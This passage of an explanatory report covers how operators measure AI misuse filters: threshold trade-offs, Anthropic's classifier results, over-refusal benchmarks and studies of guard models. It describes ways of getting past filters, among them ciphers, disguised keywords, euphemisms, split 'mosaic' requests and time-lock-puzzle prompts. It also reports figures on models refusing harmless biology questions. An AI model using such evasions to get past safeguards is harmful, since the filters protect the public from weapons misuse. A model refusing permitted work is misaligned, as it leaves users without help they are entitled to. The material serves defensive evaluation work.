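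Anthropic published the counts needed for this test in a comparison of auto mode with human review. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of each tester's permission requests with one for a dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers allowed, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. McNemar's statistic is about 782, so chance can't explain the difference. The comparison may still exaggerate auto mode's advantage in ordinary use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less reason to be careful. If many testers saw the same few commands, the results are also clustered, and the effective sample is smaller than 1,053.

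Paired results also show whether an update has made a filter miss attacks it used to catch. After Apollo Research, a UK safety company, found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Comparing only the overall miss rates would show an improvement, but not which attacks had started getting through.

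## Setting the threshold: false alarms and the standard to meet

A filter that misses fewer attacks isn't necessarily better, because its operator may simply have set a lower threshold and accepted more false alarms. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Recall | False positive rate |
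|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 50 | 80% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 200 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 500 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 3,000 | 98% | 3% |

The bypass rate ranges from 2% to 20% depending on the threshold, so it means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Each time the threshold is lowered, it also catches fewer additional harmful requests than the time before. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 100 more harmful requests and blocks 150 more harmless ones. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches only 30 more harmful requests and blocks 2,500 more harmless ones.

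### Comparing filters at the same false positive rate

Two filters can't be compared at their default thresholds, because a score of 0.5 from one developer's filter may not mean the same as 0.5 from another's. Suppose a vendor offers a second filter that catches 97% of the harmful requests and blocks 3% of the harmless ones at its default threshold of 0.5. The first filter catches 95% of the harmful requests at 0.5, but at 0.3 it catches 98% and blocks the same 3% of harmless requests as the second.

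To compare filters fairly, the tester chooses a false positive rate that the product can tolerate, adjusts each filter's threshold until it blocks that share of a sample of harmless traffic, and then compares recall. Cunningham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's classifiers, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, before measuring how many jailbreaks got through. One filter can be better at a rate of 0.1% and another at 5%. The AUC, which Fomin used to compare classifiers, summarises performance across all thresholds, including some that would block half of all harmless traffic, so the filter with the highest AUC may not be the best at the rate the product needs.

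Measuring a low false positive rate requires a large sample. A filter with a rate of 0.1% will block about ten of 10,000 harmless requests, and if it blocks exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.05% to 0.18%. Filters set to the same rate on general traffic can also differ on particular subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, the low-compute check on the model's internal activations, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though they had set all of them to flag WildChat traffic at the same rate.

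### When harmful requests are rare

At a threshold of 0.5, the first filter has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose it screens a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of them, but it also blocks 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of its blocks are therefore correct (95 / 5,095).

Better recall would hardly change this. A filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would still be wrong in 98% of its blocks. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000.

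An operator who automatically suspended every blocked user would therefore punish about 50 innocent people for each guilty one. When harmful requests are this rare, nearly everything the filter blocks is harmless, so the operator can closely estimate the false positive rate from the share of all traffic blocked (0.51% here), without labelling anything.

### Adding a second check

A second, slower check, run only on the requests the first check flagged, can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 98% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for the same million requests. In the last row, the operator has also lowered the first check's threshold to flag 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones.

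| Setup | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Requests the slow check reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 5,000 | 2% | None |
| Second check added | 93 | 100 | 48% | 5,100 |
| Second check added, first threshold lowered | 97 | 1,000 | 9% | 50,100 |

A second check used this way can clear requests that the first one flagged but can't catch any that it missed, so adding it reduces the number of harmful requests caught from 95 to 93. The last setup, which lowers the first threshold, catches more harmful requests than the single filter and blocks a fifth as many harmless ones, although the slow check reads only 5% of the traffic. If the slow check costs 20 times as much per request as the fast one, the whole system costs a tenth as much as running the slow check on everything.

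The 2% error rate in this example applies to harmless requests that the first check has already flagged by mistake. These are harder to classify than average, so a vendor's error rate for ordinary traffic will usually be too low. The operator has to measure the second check on items the first check has flagged.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements of this trade-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them. The "constitution" is a set of rules listing permitted and restricted content. A language model generates training examples from these rules, so the team can change what the classifiers block by editing the rules and retraining the classifiers.

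The first version was a prototype with deliberately strict thresholds. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In this study, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

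For the next version, the team wrote more rules about permitted content and chose the thresholds differently. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several messages
- at most 5% on WildChat conversations with a single message
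- an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The new version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks held back from training, it cut their success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and increased compute use by 23.7%.

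The best of these results come from two different filters, so they shouldn't be combined. The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attack by people. The later version refused only 0.38% more traffic, but it faced only automated attacks and its rules were narrower. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

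The 0.38% figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.59%. Sharma and colleagues also found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions. If the sample had included 100 conversations about chemistry and all 19 extra refusals had fallen on them, the overall increase would still have been 0.38%, but they would have affected 19% of the chemistry conversations.

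Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper compares four designs, ending with the combination of a probe and a classifier described at the start. Costs are relative to the 2025 design:

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
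| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The saving in computation is much larger. If the 2025 design still adds 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the final system adds less than 1%.

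Most of that saving comes from the first stage. In the third design, the small classifier passes only about 10% of traffic to the larger one, but it uses 77% of the system's compute because it runs on all traffic. The probe adds almost no compute, since it reuses numbers the model has already computed, and it escalates only 5.5% of traffic. The system then adds the two stages' scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so the second stage doesn't simply overrule the first. This works because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, with less overlap than between two separate classifiers.

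Checking an answer while the model is still writing it creates another source of false alarms, because a single high score anywhere stops the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) in training and used a running average in operation, so that one odd word is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Because this is only one event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the 2025 design. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that answered all eight target questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although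 they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Other operators can test a new threshold the same way to learn how many users it would block before enforcing it.

### Tests of over-blocking

Average refusal rates show little about how models treat people who work near a forbidden subject. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested this in biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, 398 that models should refuse for the general public and 144 that they should answer. The researchers sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models and counted a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what the prompt asked for, even with warnings attached.

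Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous prompts (96.4%), but it also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was similar, at 95.5% and 21.3%. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, so over-blocking in this test occurred mainly in the strictest models.

The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult. Ten of their 24 themes concern borderline subjects, such as virology and biosafety, and the two strictest models' wrong refusals clustered there. A 24% refusal rate on these prompts therefore doesn't predict how often a model would refuse a student's question about photosynthesis. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) used 73 simpler prompts, all harmless science and mathematics questions worded as a beginner might write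 them. Claude Opus 4.5 still apparently refused some by mistake, and its answers were the sparsest of the four assistants tested.

Marshall and colleagues note that OR-Bench found the same pattern in 32 earlier models, where those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. But a provider can block more toxic prompts without rejecting more harmless ones by improving the filter instead of moving the threshold. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its result on the harmless ones changed by no more than about 2 points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter in Google's programming interface, which had produced none of them in May.

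Scoring rules can hide the false alarms that filters cause. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test covering weapons, terrorism and crime, pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one. If a provider's filter blocks a harmful prompt, the model gets the best possible risk score for that prompt. If the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale AI doesn't count that as a refusal. A provider could therefore improve its risk score by adding an overcautious filter, with no effect on its over-refusal score.

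Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of about 13 out of 100 on this test and refused 21% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 16 and refused 7%. Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, score 13.4 and 15.6. Scale AI's leaderboard lists over-refusal scores only for older models, so a reader can't tell whether the new ones refuse fewer harmless prompts.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

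The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful given its score, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. This probability has to reflect real traffic. A score of 0.5 from a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts may correspond to a tiny probability in a product where harmful requests are rare.

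For the product with a million requests a day, the first table in this section gives the price of each step down in threshold:

| Change in threshold | Extra harmful requests caught per day | Extra harmless requests blocked per day | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 10 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 3 | 25,000 | 8,300 |

An operator who thinks a missed insult is as bad as ten false alarms shouldn't lower the threshold even to 0.7. But 8,300 false alarms may be acceptable when the aim is to catch requests for help with a biological weapon. A product that covers both subjects therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

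Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company's tests found that the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon abilities "they could not find anywhere else". Dangerous requests are also hard to distinguish from ordinary research. For example, developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom. Anthropic's filters therefore sent almost all biology questions to the weaker Opus 5.

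Users complained that harmless requests triggered the filters and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, and in August it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms or lab results now get through far more often, while the filters still stop dual-use work in virology and toxicology. The 85% figure counts all diverted requests, so it doesn't measure whether the filter still catches as many dangerous ones.

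Over-blocking can also reduce protection, because people who leave may end up with a less protected model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions. People with bad intentions can switch too. In Marshall and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts at least some of the time.

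This weakens the case for strict filters on information that any model can provide. The objection is much weaker for the most capable models, because an attacker may be unable to get their answers elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or complete enough to use, so their results don't show that DeepSeek-V3.1 is an adequate substitute.

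The strongest complaints about false alarms come from researchers who work on the subjects the filter is built to block. No single threshold can satisfy both them and the public, because a virologist and an attacker may send the same text. Marshall and colleagues therefore labelled 149 of their dangerous prompts as suitable for verified scientists but not for general users. An operator who makes this distinction can keep a strict threshold for anonymous users and relax it for people whose identity and purpose have been verified. The remaining risk is that an attacker obtains a verified account.

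### What standard a filter should meet

Developers currently choose their own answer to how low a bypass rate should be. Timm and colleagues' Minimal Standard sets a floor by requiring defences against known or easily discovered jailbreaks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has proposed something broader for biology. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

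1. Report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs once they have.
3. Assess each major way of offering the model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as the model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier.
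5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and changes.
6. Give vetted researchers special access as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access comes with looser restrictions.

Requiring both error rates would stop developers from presenting a strict threshold as a better filter. The second recommendation also covers the quality of the answers attackers get, which bypass rates leave out. Some disguises make the model less capable, so a successful attack may produce a poor answer. When Cunningham and colleagues used two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A filter that lets through only the disguise that reduces the model's capability more is safer than its bypass rate suggests.

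These recommendations mostly cover what to measure and disclose, and they don't set a maximum bypass rate. GovAI acknowledges they are incomplete, because today's tests mostly ignore account controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to combine all these measures into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a product is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. Until someone defines those levels, two companies could publish identical figures and make opposite release decisions.

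Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described one such decision on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he says that Anthropic had recently paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, attributes to work on security and alignment. Amodei also argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, and he proposes laws requiring testing and audits.

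The pause makes sense given the trade-off between misses and false alarms. When a model becomes more capable, each miss becomes more dangerous, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. Anthropic could lower the threshold, but that would cause more false alarms, and it had just spent the summer dealing with complaints about them. It could also accept the extra risk, or delay the release until a better filter catches more at the same false positive rate. The delay costs revenue, which is some reason to take the decision seriously, but outsiders can't judge whether the standard is high enough without knowing the error rates Anthropic requires.

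Operators who build on someone else's model face a smaller version of this problem whenever they upgrade. If 3% of harmful requests succeed with both the old model and the new one, the filter is no worse, but the answers that get through may be more useful to an attacker.

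## Testing against rephrasing and encoding, and why filters fail there

A filter may catch a request in plain English but miss the same request once someone misspells it, encodes it or only hints at it. A test made up of plain requests won't reveal this, so the operator has to alter the requests in these ways and measure how many more get past the filter.

### Why the same request gets through in a new form

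Suppose a shop doesn't want its assistant to discuss a rival's kettle, the Sunbird, and puts the name on a blocklist. The list matches characters, so it stops "Sunbird" but not misspellings, "Sun-bird" or "the kettle named after a flying animal". Customers understand all of these, and the language model also links them to the kettle. The operator can add likely misspellings to the list, but not every possible description of the kettle.

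A trained classifier handles variety better, but it learns whatever separates harmful from harmless examples in its training data, which may be vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model, calls this the keyword shortcut. If words about fraud appear mostly in harmful examples, the classifier learns to detect the words instead of the intent. It then blocks journalists who use those words, while fraudsters can get past it by avoiding them.

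Vocabulary alone can produce good test scores. *Baszta* (2026) compares a neural safety classifier for Polish with a much simpler model that only counts words and short letter sequences. On text similar to the training data, the neural classifier scored 0.911 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the simpler model scored 0.868. A good score on familiar text is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses more than vocabulary.

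In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chatbot answers and ran six guard models on the paraphrases. Depending on the guard model, between 36% and 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Less than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41.

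Those flip rates may be somewhat too high. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and also checked that they kept the original meaning. If 10% of the paraphrases such a checker accepts have changed the meaning, a set of ten will contain at least one bad paraphrase about 65% of the time.

Filters also tend to be smaller than the models they protect, because they have to run on every message without adding much cost or delay. The protected model may have learned a language or code that the filter didn't, so it can follow requests that the filter can't interpret.

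Users can split some requests into parts that need no disguise. A customer could ask in one conversation for the name of the star at the centre of the solar system, and in another for the word for an animal with feathers. Neither question mentions a kettle, but the two answers together form the banned name. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues call these mosaic prompts in *LLM Censorship* (2023). Their examples include malicious software whose separate parts all have legitimate uses.

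A filter that reads the whole conversation can catch some requests that have been split into parts, but not when the parts come from separate sessions, as they did in some of the Talos logs. Because the user has to know how the parts fit together, splitting is more useful to someone who wants planned work carried out than to someone who lacks the knowledge to plan it.

### Fifteen guard models and four kinds of change

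Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much detection each kind of change costs. They tested 13 guard models, along with the general-purpose Mistral-7B, which they prompted to act as a guard in two different ways. The test had 100 blatantly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, which they changed in four ways:

- Typos: one in each keyword, in five varieties
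- Disguised keywords: the important words broken up or respelled, in six varieties
- Ciphers: the text put into one of three well-known codes
- Veiled wording: euphemisms and hints, written by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning

The table shows their results averaged over all 15 models. In the last column, a prompt counts as missed if at least one form of that change got it past the filter.

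| Change | Harmful prompts missed, average variety | Missed by at least one variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | – |
| Typos | 17% | 31% |
| Disguised keywords | 18% | 42% |
| Ciphers | 70% | 92% |
| Veiled wording | 30% | One version only |

Ciphers were by far the most effective change. Veiled wording came second when each change got a single try, ahead of typos and disguised keywords. Spelling correction would not help against veiled wording, because every word is already spelled correctly.

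Llama Guard 3 8B made up more than half of guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025, so its results probably applied to many products. It missed 1% of the plain prompts, 32% of the veiled ones and 100% of those in the cipher it handled worst. With only 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the 32% figure runs from 24% to 42%.

Four models from IBM's Granite Guardian family seemed to hold up much better. The harmless prompts show why this is misleading:

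| Change | Granite: harmful missed | Granite: harmless flagged | Other 11: harmful missed | Other 11: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 9% | Under 1% |
| Typos | 1% | 22% | 23% | 1% |
| Disguised keywords | 1% | 42% | 24% | 6% |
| Ciphers | 36% | 61% | 82% | 18% |
| Veiled wording | 6% | Not tested | 39% | Not tested |

The Granite models caught nearly all the misspelled harmful prompts, but they also flagged many misspelled harmless ones, apparently because they had learned to treat odd-looking text as dangerous. One kind of keyword disguise made all four models flag at least 92% of the harmless prompts. Their most impressive result was on veiled wording, which can't be detected from spelling, but without veiled harmless prompts for comparison, we can't tell how much of that result came from understanding what the prompts meant.

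The cipher results are the clearest evidence that the guard models weren't responding to the meaning of the text. With one of the three codes, one Granite model flagged all 200 prompts and the other three models flagged none, so none of the four distinguished harmful messages from harmless ones. A test that used only harmful prompts would have given the first model a perfect score and the others zero.

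Another experiment suggests that some guard models had learned to recognise a particular jailbreak. The Granite models missed at most 2% of harmful prompts inside a published template that wraps requests in layers of fiction. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, between 29% and 98% of the prompts got through in at least one version, depending on the model.

These results cover English prompts and open models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and newer versions have since replaced most of those models. The harmful prompts were also unusually blatant, so subtler ones might get through more often.

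### From a missed prompt to a harmful answer

A prompt that gets past the filter causes harm only if the protected model can interpret it and complies. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using harmful requests in two full encodings and in a milder form with letters removed. On average, only 1.3% of the attempts succeeded.

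The milder form succeeded 3.5% of the time on average and 9% against the weakest model, compared with about 0.2% for the full encodings. The disguises that best hide a request from a filter may therefore hide it from a small model too. More capable models can read more codes, so these low rates may not apply to a leading model. The figures also don't separate cases where a model didn't understand the request from cases where it understood and refused.

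### Measuring the loss for each kind of change

An operator can run a similar test with the items already in the test set:

1. Select harmful items that the filter catches in their plain form, and harmless ones that it passes.
2. Apply one class of change at a time to both groups, including an ordinary rewording as a control.
3. Check that each changed item still means the same thing, and that the protected model can read it.
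4. Run the filter at its usual threshold.
5. For each class, report the share of harmful items it now misses and the share of harmless items it now flags.

Starting with items the filter already catches separates the effect of rephrasing or encoding from weaknesses the filter already had. But this test misses cases where the change may lead the filter to catch an item it used to miss, so the operator should also run the full set before quoting an overall bypass rate.

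The control matters because some items score barely above the threshold, and almost any edit would push them below it. If the filter stops catching 5% of the items after ordinary rewording and 15% after typos are added, the typos themselves account for only about 10 percentage points.

Suppose the operator starts with 200 items of each kind and gets these invented results:

| Class of change | Harmful items still readable | Of those, still caught | Loss | Harmless items newly flagged |
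|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording | 196 | 186 | 5% | 1% |
| Typos | 198 | 168 | 15% | 2% |
| Disguised keywords | 190 | 171 | 10% | 30% |
| Encoding | 120 | 12 | 90% | 0% |

The filter does better on disguised keywords than on typos in the loss column, but it also flags 30% of the harmless items with disguised keywords, so it is probably reacting to the spelling, as the Granite models did. The encoding row excludes 80 items that the protected model couldn't read. The operator should keep those items, because a future model may be able to read them.

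People can check what a misspelled or reworded prompt means. To test whether the protected model can read an encoded prompt, the tester can put harmless questions into the same code and see whether the model answers them correctly. With harmful questions, a refusal could be mistaken for a failure to understand.

Few customers encode a harmless question, so the tester should also include ordinary text that happens to look disguised. A filter that blocks such text will annoy real customers. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes guardrails for AI agents, pairs each class of disguise with an innocent lookalike, such as a question about why web addresses contain "%20" instead of a space, or one about the delivery of order A7B3D.

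### Cleaning up and decoding the text

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the filter checks it, and doesn't require retraining the filter. A normaliser might replace lookalike letters from other alphabets, delete invisible characters, remove spaces inserted between the letters of a word and shorten runs of repeated letters.

*Baszta* tests a normaliser, code that undoes alterations to text, on 520 harmful Polish prompts altered in six ways. The classifier gives each prompt a separate verdict in each of five categories. On average, the alterations changed 8.7% of these verdicts without the normaliser and 3.0% with it. The normaliser completely reversed the lookalike letters, but when several alterations were combined, it only reduced changed verdicts from 12.4% to 7.8%. The same team wrote both the alterations and the normaliser, so these figures don't show how it would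 perform against an attacker who invents new alterations.

Normalisation can also damage harmless text. If the shop's filter removes all spaces and punctuation, "We saw the sun. Birds were singing." contains "sunbird". A rule that turns digits back into letters would corrupt order number A7B3D. The Polish normaliser avoids some of this by leaving numbers, email addresses and web addresses unchanged. Matching both the original and the cleaned text keeps the filter from losing information, but it then raises false alarms from both versions.

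A filter needs to decode encoded text before scanning it. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that make payments, the input scanner caught lookalike letters, invisible characters and instructions in several languages without a decoding step, but it missed two common encodings. The study recommends adding a decoding step for those. If someone puts one encoding inside another, the filter would have to decode repeatedly until the text stops changing and scan the result each time. The study describes this approach but didn't test it.

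Repeated decoding takes time, so the operator needs a limit on the number of layers and a rule for text that is still unreadable after that. Refusing such text does little harm in a shop's chatbot, but it would block a lot of normal work in a coding assistant, where users often paste in encoded data. Decoding also works only for codes the operator has thought of, and a user can make up a new one and explain it to the model.

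### Checking the answer too

An encoded question may produce an answer in plain language, which an output filter can read. Xin and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation filter on requests hidden inside computer code. It flagged 3% to 5% of the prompts, but 19% to 36% of the answers from three open models.

Many of those answers were harmless, so the filter may have caught a larger share of the harmful ones than even 36% suggests. For Llama 3.1, the filter flagged 24% of the answers and the judge classified 38% as harmful, so the filter could have caught up to 63% of the harmful ones. An operator who expects disguised prompts should therefore be reluctant to drop the output check to save money.

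The output check delays the answer if the filter has to read all of it first, and the operator pays for the model to write the answer even if the filter blocks it. The check also fails if the user persuades the model to encode its answer.

### Training on altered examples

If a classifier fails on altered text because its training data contained none, its developer can add some. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this for a small Russian and English guard model, applying eight kinds of alteration to both harmful and harmless examples. They then tested the model on plain Russian requests and on altered versions of the same requests. The alterations raised the miss rate from 4.1% to 12.3% and the false positive rate from 5.3% to 13.9%.

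The model did worst on informal rewriting, a kind of alteration it hadn't trained on, where it missed 30.7% of the harmful requests. Small differences mattered even for alterations it had trained on. One of these imitates typing with the wrong keyboard layout, and an early version of the training data handled a few letters differently from the test. The model trained on that version missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered this way. It missed 12.5% after the team matched the letters and rebalanced the training data, but we can't tell how much each fix contributed.

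Oblakov and colleagues added data in six rounds and changed the training method once. When the model got better at catching altered harmful requests, it tended to flag more altered harmless ones, and vice versa. They kept the model at 0.6 billion parameters throughout, so a larger one might have avoided this trade-off.

Training can also make a guardrail model less reliant on keywords. For each harmful subcategory, *HaloGuard 1.0* adds harmless examples with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. It also includes both harmful and harmless examples in each of its 46 languages, because a model trained with only the harmful ones translated could learn to treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of danger.

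Pinneri and Louizos instead trained guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer a similar score, which requires no human labels. Average flip rates fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a standard test rose for five of the six models. When they used the average of the paraphrases' scores as the target, the models flipped less often partly because they rated more text as safe, and their accuracy fell. A method that usually set the target towards the less safe end of the scores worked better.

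The benefits carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Llama Guard's flip rate for confidently unsafe answers dropped from 58% to 37%, but its rate for confidently safe ones rose from 6% to 10%. Granite Guardian showed the same pattern. An operator who adopts this kind of training should therefore check for both false alarms and misses in unfamiliar styles.

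### Using a more capable filter

A larger guard model may be able to read text that a smaller one can't. Oblakov and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Gen on the altered Russian requests:

| Parameters | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21% | 12% | 37 milliseconds |
| 4 billion | 18% | 4% | 97 milliseconds |
| 8 billion | 15% | 5% | 153 milliseconds |

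The largest model took about four times as long as the smallest and missed about a quarter fewer harmful requests. Size wasn't the only factor, since the specialised 0.6-billion-parameter model missed 13% in the same comparison and took 14 milliseconds, although it wrongly flagged 13%. Its developers had used this test set while building it, which gave it an advantage.

A filter as capable as the protected model would catch more rephrased and encoded messages, but running it on every message could double the cost of the service. The operator could reserve it for suspicious messages, as in the two-stage systems described earlier. The first check would then have to send anything it can't read to the stronger filter. A simple test for unusual characters or undecodable text could identify these messages without judging whether they are harmful.

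### Theoretical limits

Even a very good filter may have limits that training can't remove. Glukhov and colleagues give three arguments for this. The first uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. A filter for a model that reads and writes code therefore can't classify all code correctly.

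The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also rules out only a filter that is never wrong. A filter could still correctly classify nearly all the programs people send it, or block the ones it can't analyse.

Their second argument concerns reversible codes. Suppose a filter must block any text that its reader can decode into a forbidden text. Two people could agree that "nice weather" means "Sunbird", so the shop's filter would have to block "nice weather". They could choose a code that gives any other phrase the same meaning, so a filter without access to the user's code must block everything or nothing.

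This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, that the user can reverse it, and that the filter judges only the answer. In practice, the user usually has to explain the code to the model, so a filter that also reads the request has some evidence of it. Glukhov and colleagues agree that the proof doesn't cover such filters, though they expect these filters to face the other two problems.

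The third argument extends the mosaic prompts described earlier. If a system can give even two different answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user can in principle extract any text by asking for one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, "Sunbird" would take 56 questions. A page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions, which an operator who monitors accounts has a good chance of noticing.

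Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to make a different argument, based on the gap in computing power between the filter and the model. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n:

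r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Someone who doesn't know them has to do the t squarings one after another, and as far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 33. The slow way takes ten squarings. The shortcut uses (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 20. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can feasibly work them out from n.

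In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, or even tell that the prompt contains one.

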